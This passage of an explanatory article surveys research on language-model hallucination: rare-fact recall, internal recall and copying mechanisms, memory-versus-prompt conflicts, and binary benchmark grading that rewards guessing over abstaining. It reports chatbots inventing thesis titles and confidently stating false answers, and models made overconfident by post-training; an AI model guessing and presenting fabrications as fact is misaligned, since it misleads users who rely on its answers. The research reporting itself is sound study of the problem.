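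The counts are rough. When the team read 300 of the documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether questions about obscure things are harder in general, which could have explained the result. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

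To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another without the documents relevant to a selection of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had few, because the original model had already done badly on them.

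*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and a version of GPT-3, the leading model of its day, scored 19%. Increasing model size improved accuracy mostly on popular subjects. The pattern was weaker for questions about a person's or place's country, apparently because a model can often guess the country from the name. The birthday theorem does not cover such partly predictable facts.

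Both groups concluded that bigger models would not solve the problem any time soon. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that, to match people or the best search-based systems on questions about rare facts, a model would need at least a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than BLOOM had. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, although the newer evidence uses different questions.

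### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. One of its examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

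To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the answer and asked it to continue. They also tried the same passage with a direct question at the end. The passage doesn't contain the answer, but it resembles text that was probably in the model's pretraining data. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either version.

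To test recall, Calderon and colleagues asked the model four questions without the passage. Two followed the original direction (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). The model had to be right more than half the time on each of the four. They ran the test both with thinking, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and without it.

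The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11% or 12% with thinking. The problem for small models was storing the facts in the first place. Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts, and the version with 27 billion had failed to store 23%.

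The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The recall figures cover only facts the model had stored.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The gap between common and rare facts was 5 percentage points for storage and more than 21 for recall. Older work found that models make more errors on rare facts. For a strong recent model, those errors seem to come mainly from failures of recall, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Thinking helped most with the rare facts.

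Part of the overall gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored with one success out of two, but counted as recalled only with four out of four, so a model that reliably answered three of the four questions would still fail. A passage of about 100 words could also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. The comparison between rare and popular facts is more convincing, because both had to meet the same standard.

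Results from multiple-choice questions also suggest that models learn the connection in the reverse direction. Most models did worse on the reversed questions when they had to produce the answer themselves. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when the models could choose from a list, they did no worse on the reversed questions.

These findings are consistent with the birthday theorem, which gives a minimum error rate, so errors can also have other causes. The two also deal with different facts. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to include it in pretraining, and other websites often repeat its contents. A birthday that appears in a single obituary is much less likely to be stored. When a chatbot gets a well-documented fact wrong, it may be worth asking again with thinking turned on. Thinking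 is unlikely to help with a private person's birthday, since there may be nothing to recall. In the tests, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models built for thinking had missed, but no more than about a fifth of the facts they hadn't stored.

### When the answer is in the prompt

The birthday theorem assumes that the question gives no clue to the answer. A pasted biography breaks that assumption, because the model can follow a simple rule: find the answer in the text and copy it. The same rule works for Einstein or for someone who appears in no training document. Models see many examples of copying, because training text often quotes or restates what came earlier. Copying is more like grammar than like a birthday, because a model can learn it once and apply it to new cases.

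This is an inference from the theory, since the theorem doesn't cover supplied text. If it is right, a fact's rarity should matter much less when the answer is in the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found evidence for this when they gave GPT-Neo, a family of small models, the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding each answer. Accuracy rose dramatically, most of all for rare facts. The models even did slightly better on questions with fewer relevant training documents, the reverse of the usual pattern. People showed the same trend, probably because Wikipedia pages on obscure subjects are shorter and the questions about them simpler.

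The inference covers only content that the model can copy or reword, so it doesn't extend to tasks like counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 got that count wrong in May 2025. So did Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. Kalai and colleagues put this difficulty in the same category as the trigram model's trouble with "her mind" and "his mind". In both cases, the errors come from a model badly suited to an existing pattern, not from rare facts.

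DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, reasons before answering and counts the letters reliably by spelling out the word and checking each letter. The two models probably had similar training data, so the difference seems to come from how they handle the task. But R1 also invented a Harvard thesis for Kalai. Reasoning can't supply a thesis title that the model never stored, although it can break a word from the prompt into letters the model can count.

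Reasoning also can't solve some tasks, even when the user supplies all the material. If a user pastes in a message encrypted with a strong cipher and asks what it means, the prompt determines the answer, but working it out without the key would take an impractical amount of computation, so the model should say it doesn't know.

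## What happens inside a model when it recalls a fact and when it copies from the prompt?

So far, the difference between recalling and copying has been inferred from which questions models get right. Researchers can also test it directly in open models by disabling or altering a small part of the model and checking which tasks fail. These experiments mostly support the distinction, although the two processes share some parts. Many of the details come from models that are small or several years old.

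### Two kinds of layer

Today's chatbots nearly all use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest version of GPT-2. Each layer makes two additions to the list for each token:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward part of the layer adds. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

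The feed-forward part handles each token separately. Only attention can move information from one token to another. It consists of many small units called heads (Llama 2 7B has 1,024 in total). For each token $i$, a head gives a weight $w_{ij}$ to that token and to every token before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted sum:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, V x_j$$

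The matrix $V$, fixed by training, determines what the head passes on. If nearly all the head's attention weight falls on one earlier token, it in effect copies information from that token.

To a reasonable first approximation, feed-forward layers store knowledge and attention moves it around, though this common shorthand is too simple.

### How a name leads to a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a model gets "Seattle" when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 three times on each prompt. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one list of numbers that the model had computed in the first run. If that brought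 "Seattle" back, the restored list must have carried much of the missing information.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one list, at the last token of the name and about a third of the way up the layers, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The word "Seattle" isn't in the prompt, so the feed-forward layers seem to supply the association as the model processes the name.

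The team then changed one matrix in one feed-forward layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. Edits made this way produced the new answer in 99.8% of cases on a standard test. Other researchers have since changed facts by editing layers where this kind of tracing does not locate them, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the remaining steps of recall in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, the study used about 1,200 facts that the model got right. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

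The early feed-forward layers first add many associations to the list at the last token of the name. Converting the list into words roughly shows what these associations are. For Iron Man, the top words included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Disabling ten early feed-forward layers in a row cut this share by about 88%, while disabling attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

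Next, attention passes the relation ("is owned by") to the final token of the prompt. Attention heads in higher layers then transfer the matching attribute from the name to the final token. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final token to the name in these layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

This last step picks out the right answer rather than just passing on the word most strongly associated with the name. On average, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th among the words associated with the name before the attention heads moved it to first place. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's own parameters linked the name to the answer, so attention stores some facts too.

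Other designs may store most facts in attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-style models but finds that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention. Attention also matters for reciting memorised text. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing selected attention heads from three models reduced verbatim recitation by 44% to 94% without making the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

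A model could produce a wrong but plausible answer by this route. A name may bring up dozens of words from the right field even if the requested fact isn't among them, and the later layers still have to produce an answer. ChatGPT's invented thesis title for Kalai, which included "Online Algorithms" and "Machine Learning", looks like a result of this. But nobody has traced how the model produced that title, and Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers.

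### How a model copies

Copying uses a different mechanism. Suppose a model is turning Kalai's biography into bullet points and has just written "Probabilistic", the first word of the real thesis title. In the biography, the next word is "and". A head in an early layer has already added a record of the previous token to each token's list, so the list for "and" contains a record of "Probabilistic". A second head in a later layer matches the word just written with that record, puts most of its weight on "and", and makes the model more likely to write "and" next. By repeating this process, the model reproduces the title token by token.

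The second head is an induction head. The early study *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) links these heads to a more general ability of models to predict later parts of a text better than earlier ones, because they have more text to work from.

The simple version of this mechanism finds an ambiguous match after "and", because a biography contains many words that follow "and". Some induction heads deal with this by adapting to the wider context, according to *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers disabled every induction head in three small models predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level, and the one with 3 billion became much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

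To paraphrase, a model has to carry over the meaning of words as well as copy them exactly. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads that copy the meaning of a whole word instead of the next token. The two sets barely overlap. Disabling the meaning-copying heads made models worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but they could still copy text exactly. Models could still translate without the token-copying heads, but they could no longer copy nonsense.

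After the team disabled 32 of the token-copying heads, Llama 2 7B paraphrased sentences it was asked to copy. It changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "have caught myself many times" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop in a different style without changing what it did. All four models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results for the oldest, Pythia, were less clear.

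Both sets of heads work in an ordinary chatbot, so it can normally copy text exactly with ease, but the experiment shows that a model can keep a sentence's meaning while losing its wording. A milder form of this loss might explain proofreading changes like "On-line" to "Online" in a thesis title, although Feucht and colleagues did not test this.

### Finding the right passage

A model has to find an answer in a long document before it can copy it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid one sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text. The sentence recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco. They asked the model what a visitor to the city should do and counted how often each attention head put its greatest weight on the token the model was about to write.

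Only about 3% to 6% of heads did this for at least a tenth of the answer's tokens. The team called them retrieval heads and found them in every model they examined, including models as large as 34 billion parameters and one that combined eight 7-billion-parameter networks. Chat versions of a model used nearly the same heads as the base model, so the ability seems to come from pretraining.

When the team disabled the strongest retrieval heads, the model gave only part of the answer, such as the sandwich without the park. When they disabled more, it invented an answer and recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. The invented sentence was fluent, and a reader could not have told from it that the model had failed to use the document. Disabling about 5% of a model's heads in this way brought every model's score on the test below 50%, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less.

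A more realistic test used questions about recent news articles, whose contents Mistral 7B could not have learned in training. Disabling retrieval heads lowered its score by up to 23%. But disabling them made almost no difference when the model answered standard exam questions without intermediate steps. This contrast is the best evidence that the two routes are separate.

The separation was weaker when the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering. In that case, disabling retrieval heads made its answers much worse, because the model has to refer back to the question and to its own earlier steps. Today's chatbots often reason this way, so answering a question probably depends partly on copying even when the user supplies no document.

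Retrieval heads can't account for every task that uses supplied text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that identifying heads by counting exact copies misses those that help with paraphrasing or with reasoning about a passage. The meaning-copying heads would be an example.

### Familiar names with missing details

A model that can't recall a fact could decline to answer. In 2025, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described a method for tracing the steps inside a model. Its researchers used the method to study what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, answers a question or declines.

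Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about that name and replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Inside the model, the researchers found a group of signals that promoted such replies and were active by default whenever a user asked something. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, other signals linked to familiar names suppressed this group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially strengthened the familiar-name signals for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random.

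A model can recognise a name without having the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The familiar-name signals were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

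This plausibly explains many fabrications. The name is familiar enough to turn off the default refusal, and the model then fills in the missing detail with something typical of the person's field. Kalai's name may have had this effect on the chatbots that invented thesis titles. But the explanation is incomplete, because activating the signals for an unfamiliar name was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the signals' normal activity.

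Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in open models. They tested the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, as well as Llama 3.1 8B, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. One signal responded to familiar names of all four kinds, and another to unfamiliar ones, including altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the unfamiliar-name signal made the smaller Gemma decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

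The unfamiliar-name signal also interferes with recall by reducing the weight that later heads put on the name. These heads would otherwise transfer the attribute in the last step of the route found by Geva and colleagues. Ferrando and colleagues found the signals in the base model, before post-training. Post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to the model's tendency to decline.

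A signal inside the model doesn't necessarily show up in what the model writes about itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an entity, its answers leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities.

### When memory and the prompt disagree

A user who supplies a text normally wants the model to use it even where it contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that final has to take the new champion from the prompt.

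*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) tested this kind of conflict with prompts that give a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. Some attention heads ("memory heads") favoured the memorised answer, Warsaw, and others favoured the answer in the prompt, London. Changing the strength of a single head could change which answer the model gave. Weakening a memory head worked best, and it was easier to push the model towards the answer in the prompt than towards the memorised one. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) maps both kinds of head in other models, the largest being Llama 2 13B, and removes some to settle conflicts.

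*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using about 47,000 prompts, and added five other kinds of fact. On average, models gave the memorised answer 30% of the time for capitals, 58% for official languages and 7% for company headquarters. A low figure can mean that a model had not memorised the facts, rather than that it deferred to the prompt. Some of the smaller models could not name any of the book authors even when nothing in the prompt contradicted the correct answer.

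Larger models relied more on memory, which makes sense because they store more facts. A better-informed model therefore isn't necessarily better at following a document. In 17 of the 31 models, the model also answered from memory more often for countries that people write about more. The largest model didn't show this pattern, perhaps because it had also learned the countries people write less about well.

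Changing only the form of the question moved one model's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent supporting passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the prompt, typically by 19 points. Post-training had no consistent effect. It reduced Qwen3 models' reliance on memory by about 13 points on average but increased it by about 21 points in the standard chat versions of Ministral 3, made by the French company Mistral.

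When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, one Pythia model followed the prompt 93% of the time instead of 29%. The same text had the opposite effect in some other models, which is hard to explain. They conclude that the balance between memory and prompt isn't a fixed property of a model. They also cite work showing that heads can switch between promoting the remembered answer and promoting the prompt's answer when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head is unlikely to be a reliable fix.

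These prompts are much barer than a normal chatbot request, and they don't tell the model to rely on the supplied text. A user who pastes in a full report and asks for a summary gives the model a coherent passage and a clear instruction, so the model is likely to follow the text far more often than these averages suggest.

### Unfaithful answers from an accurate source

Models can also make claims that a supplied passage doesn't support, even when the passage is accurate and relevant. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for the cause in Llama 2 7B, using replies to supplied documents. People had already marked the hallucinations in these replies.

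The researchers calculated two scores for each reply. One measured how closely the words the model wrote matched the parts of the document that the attention heads had weighted most. The other measured how much each feed-forward layer changed the model's predictions, a rough indication of how much stored knowledge the layer added. In the unfaithful replies, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had lower scores for using the document than in the faithful replies, and the later feed-forward layers had higher scores for adding stored knowledge.

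The heads most closely associated with hallucination tended to be ones that copy. They had usually found the right part of the document, but the model lost the information while writing the reply. Wu and colleagues created a different failure, in which the model could no longer find the passage.

To test for cause and effect, the team disrupted the copying heads and amplified the later feed-forward layers. Both changes made the model worse at predicting faithful replies than the same changes to other parts did. This shows that faithful replies depend on the balance between these heads and layers, but not that a shift in the balance caused each of the original errors.

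Combining the two scores also gives a way to detect unfaithful replies. Researchers often measure detectors by the probability that a randomly chosen bad reply gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Sun and colleagues' detector scored 0.75 to 0.82 on the main dataset across three Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. The best competing methods scored only about 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so the explanation may be more valuable than the detector.

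### Facts that a model can recall but doesn't use

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows another way for learned associations to override a prompt, using a pair of tests called TrapQA. The first test has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi but add that the person did *not* formulate special relativity. The right answer is Fermi, but a model may still choose Einstein because the phrase "special relativity" is strongly associated with him.

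The researchers also asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. The table's last column shows the share of errors where the model had answered both of these simpler questions correctly. All four models ran with little or no thinking.

| Model | Wrong with names only | Wrong with both profiles supplied | Errors where it got both facts right separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
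| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |

More than half of each model's errors were about facts that it could apparently recall when asked directly. Some of those direct answers may have been lucky, but luck could hardly explain why the profiles nearly eliminated the errors. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate may not be fairly comparable with the others'.

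In the second test, the prompt supplies everything the model needs, but even recent commercial models make errors. One question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be there. Across 500 everyday questions of this kind, DeepSeek got 36.4% wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%. The questions are designed to trick models, so these rates are a poor guide to how often they fail on ordinary requests.

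Hu, Tong and colleagues explain both results by how often associations occur in training. In their mathematical model, the ratio between the probabilities of the wrong and right answers depends on how common the two associations are. But the proof assumes that the prompt does not change which answer is more plausible, even though the deciding fact should change this. They present this as a simplified case.

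Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so the errors can't be explained simply by models favouring the more famous name. Hu, Tong and colleagues suggest that the link between a person and a particular award, institution or discovery matters instead. That is plausible, but they could not measure how often those links occur in the companies' training data or look inside the models, and they describe their evidence as behavioural.

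### Do true and false answers come from the same process?

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that calling a chatbot's errors hallucinations is misleading, because the word suggests a fault in a process that normally tracks the truth. On their view, the model always produces likely-sounding text, and some of it happens to be true. Research on recall and copying seems to contradict this, since researchers can damage a model's ability to copy while leaving its recall almost untouched.

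The disagreement is smaller than it looks because it mixes two comparisons. Copying and recall do seem to differ inside the model, but the philosophers have a stronger case when the comparison is between correct and incorrect recall. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separate hallucinations based on a misleading learned association from those with no such basis. They argue that the first kind looks much like correct recall inside the model, because both rely on strong associations in the parameters. If so, the internal signals show whether a model is drawing on stored associations, but not whether the result is true.

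Right and wrong answers differ somewhat inside small models, but not enough for a program that reads the model's internal activity to tell them apart reliably. Ferrando and colleagues found a single signal in a small Gemma model that separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. On the TrapQA questions about scientists, though, three detectors that read the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.57 to 0.66, and methods based on the model's uncertainty scored no higher than 0.58.

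The copying route doesn't check for truth either. A retrieval head would copy "Mars" from a document that places the 2024 Olympics there as readily as it would copy "Paris". So the philosophers could accept the experimental findings on retrieval heads and still hold that nothing in the model aims at truth. Their argument would go too far only if someone took it to mean that all of a chatbot's statements deserve equal trust, since a copied statement is as reliable as the text it came from.

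It is uncertain how far the separation holds in the largest chatbots. Apart from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, all the experiments here that altered a model's internal workings used open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Outside researchers can't disable heads in a model whose parameters are private, but they can still check its answers against a source. When Hu, Tong and colleagues gave a separate checking program the full profiles of both scientists, it distinguished Llama's right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.987.

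## Why do chatbots guess instead of saying they do not know?

A model's internal signals separate right answers from wrong ones only roughly, but that would be enough for a chatbot to decline the questions it is most likely to get wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots often guess anyway in large part because most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for declining. This argument concerns why post-training doesn't remove a model's errors, while their theorem about facts that appear only once in the training data explains why the model makes errors after pretraining.

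### A guess can only help

Most tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero.

Suppose a model answers birthday questions by picking dates at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right each time. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 27 right and state more than 9,900 false birthdays. A model that always replied "I don't know" would state nothing false, but it would rank last on accuracy.

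Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, the best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. At least one possible answer must have some chance of earning the point, and an abstention has none. Web search doesn't change the result, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

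GPT-5 mini and the older o4-mini had similar accuracy but very different error rates on the FACTS closed-book questions. Kalai and colleagues report the same pattern in OpenAI's blog post for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (thinking) | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

For the 2026 paper, the team tested o4-mini and GPT-5 mini again and got similar results, with o4-mini ahead on accuracy by 20.6% to 16.0%. The team then told the models to guess if unsure, because only right answers would count. GPT-5 mini almost stopped abstaining and took the lead, by 21.8% to 20.2%. The older model, o4-mini, had scored higher at first because it was more willing to guess, not because it knew more.

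The same figures suggest that GPT-5 mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. By default, it was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. When it had to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and gained only about 6 right answers. That is roughly one in eleven, assuming the instruction didn't change how it did on the questions it was already answering. Binary grading counted its abstentions as failures, although they had prevented about 56 false statements per hundred questions.

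### Nine benchmarks out of ten

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards to find out how common binary grading is. They include multiple-choice exams (GPQA and MMLU-Pro), mathematics problems (Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH), software repairs (SWE-bench) and expert-level questions from dozens of fields (Humanity's Last Exam). Nine of the ten give no credit for answering "I don't know".

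The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" can therefore earn some credit, but probably less than a helpful reply with invented facts.

Language models also grade several of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct, which further rewards guessing over saying "I don't know."

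Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the team chose prominent ones. One of the leaderboards comes from HELM, a much larger collection of tests, some of which do accept "I don't know" as an answer. For example, a test for bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

Several of the nine benchmarks also have little to do with recalling facts. Declining to answer is more of a failure when the task is to repair code than when it is to recall a birthday. Still, Kalai and colleagues point out that SWE-bench scores a faulty repair the same as a reply that admits uncertainty, and many users would want to know which one they had received.

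Researchers have already built tests for hallucination, but adding more may not help much, because a model that abstains when unsure does better on those tests and worse on nearly all the others. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with chatbots' habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which a developer could fix with a single dedicated test because dropping the word hardly affects any other score. They therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored instead.

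### What a wrong answer should cost

The obvious change is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right should answer only if its average score would be above zero:

$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The fraction on the right is the confidence threshold, $t$. Solving for the penalty gives

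$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A test designer can therefore decide how sure a model should be before it answers, and work out the penalty for wrong answers from that. The last column of the table shows what happens to a model that is 60% sure.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
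| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

At 60% confidence, the model should answer if the penalty is 1 and abstain if it is 3. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds.)

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If an abstention earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns 0, guessing again raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. Examiners have used such rules on people for decades. Kalai and colleagues list examples including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT.

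No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, but an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous, especially if it is too high. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how much better each is than the next.

### Telling the model the rules

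The right penalty for a wrong answer varies, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in the question, which they call an open rubric. In one version, the model is told that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. When there is no penalty, the model is instructed to make its best guess.

If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, a developer has to decide in advance how cautious to make the model. When the actual penalty differs from the one the model was tuned for, a model that guesses more or less often will score higher. Stating the penalty in the prompt could in principle let a single model do best at every penalty, because it could guess when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high.

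The team tested the idea with a simple method for reducing hallucination. A model answers a question twice, then checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The table shows the method's effect on four models' SimpleQA results when the prompt doesn't mention scoring. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

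| Model | Right: normal | Right: with the check | Wrong: normal | Wrong: with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it.

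When the prompt included the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties in the previous table. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55.

The result at zero penalty deserves less weight because the researchers changed the method for that case. The prompt told the model never to abstain, so they had it pick the better of its two answers, which added one or two points. The check also beat normal answering when they applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, so the penalty alone is enough for caution to improve the score. Stating the rule also keeps a cautious model from appearing to know less than it does on an accuracy test. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37% without instructions and 46% when told to guess.

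The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the check, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have done better by declining every question. Either they overestimated their chances of being right or they didn't act on their doubts.

### What post-training does to confidence

Some of this overconfidence may arise in post-training. Kalai and colleagues reprint two plots from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that adjusts a model to earn high scores. OpenAI grouped the model's answers to multiple-choice questions by the probability the model had given them, then measured the percentage of correct answers in each group. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities closely matched those percentages, so GPT-4 was right about 70% of the time on answers it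 rated at 70%. They matched less closely afterwards.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the plots cover only a choice between four letters, so they don't show how well a current chatbot could judge a thesis title that it wrote itself. Poor calibration is a problem when post-training makes a model more confident than its knowledge justifies, but it isn't always harmful.

Teaching a model new facts may also make it more likely to hallucinate. Developers fine-tune a model on example replies, some of which contain facts it didn't learn in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of such examples. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and it hallucinated more as it eventually learned them. Kalai and colleagues summarise the pattern as an early fall in hallucination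 followed by a rise.

A plausible explanation is that, besides teaching facts, these examples repeatedly train the model on confident replies that nothing in its parameters supports, so it may learn to reply confidently whether or not it has the answer. If so, developers could fine-tune on facts the model already has, stop before it has fully memorised the others, or use "I don't know" as the reply where it lacks the answer. Post-training can also teach abstention, since it seems to connect a model's signal for unfamiliar names to its tendency to decline.

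### A benchmark that subtracts wrong answers

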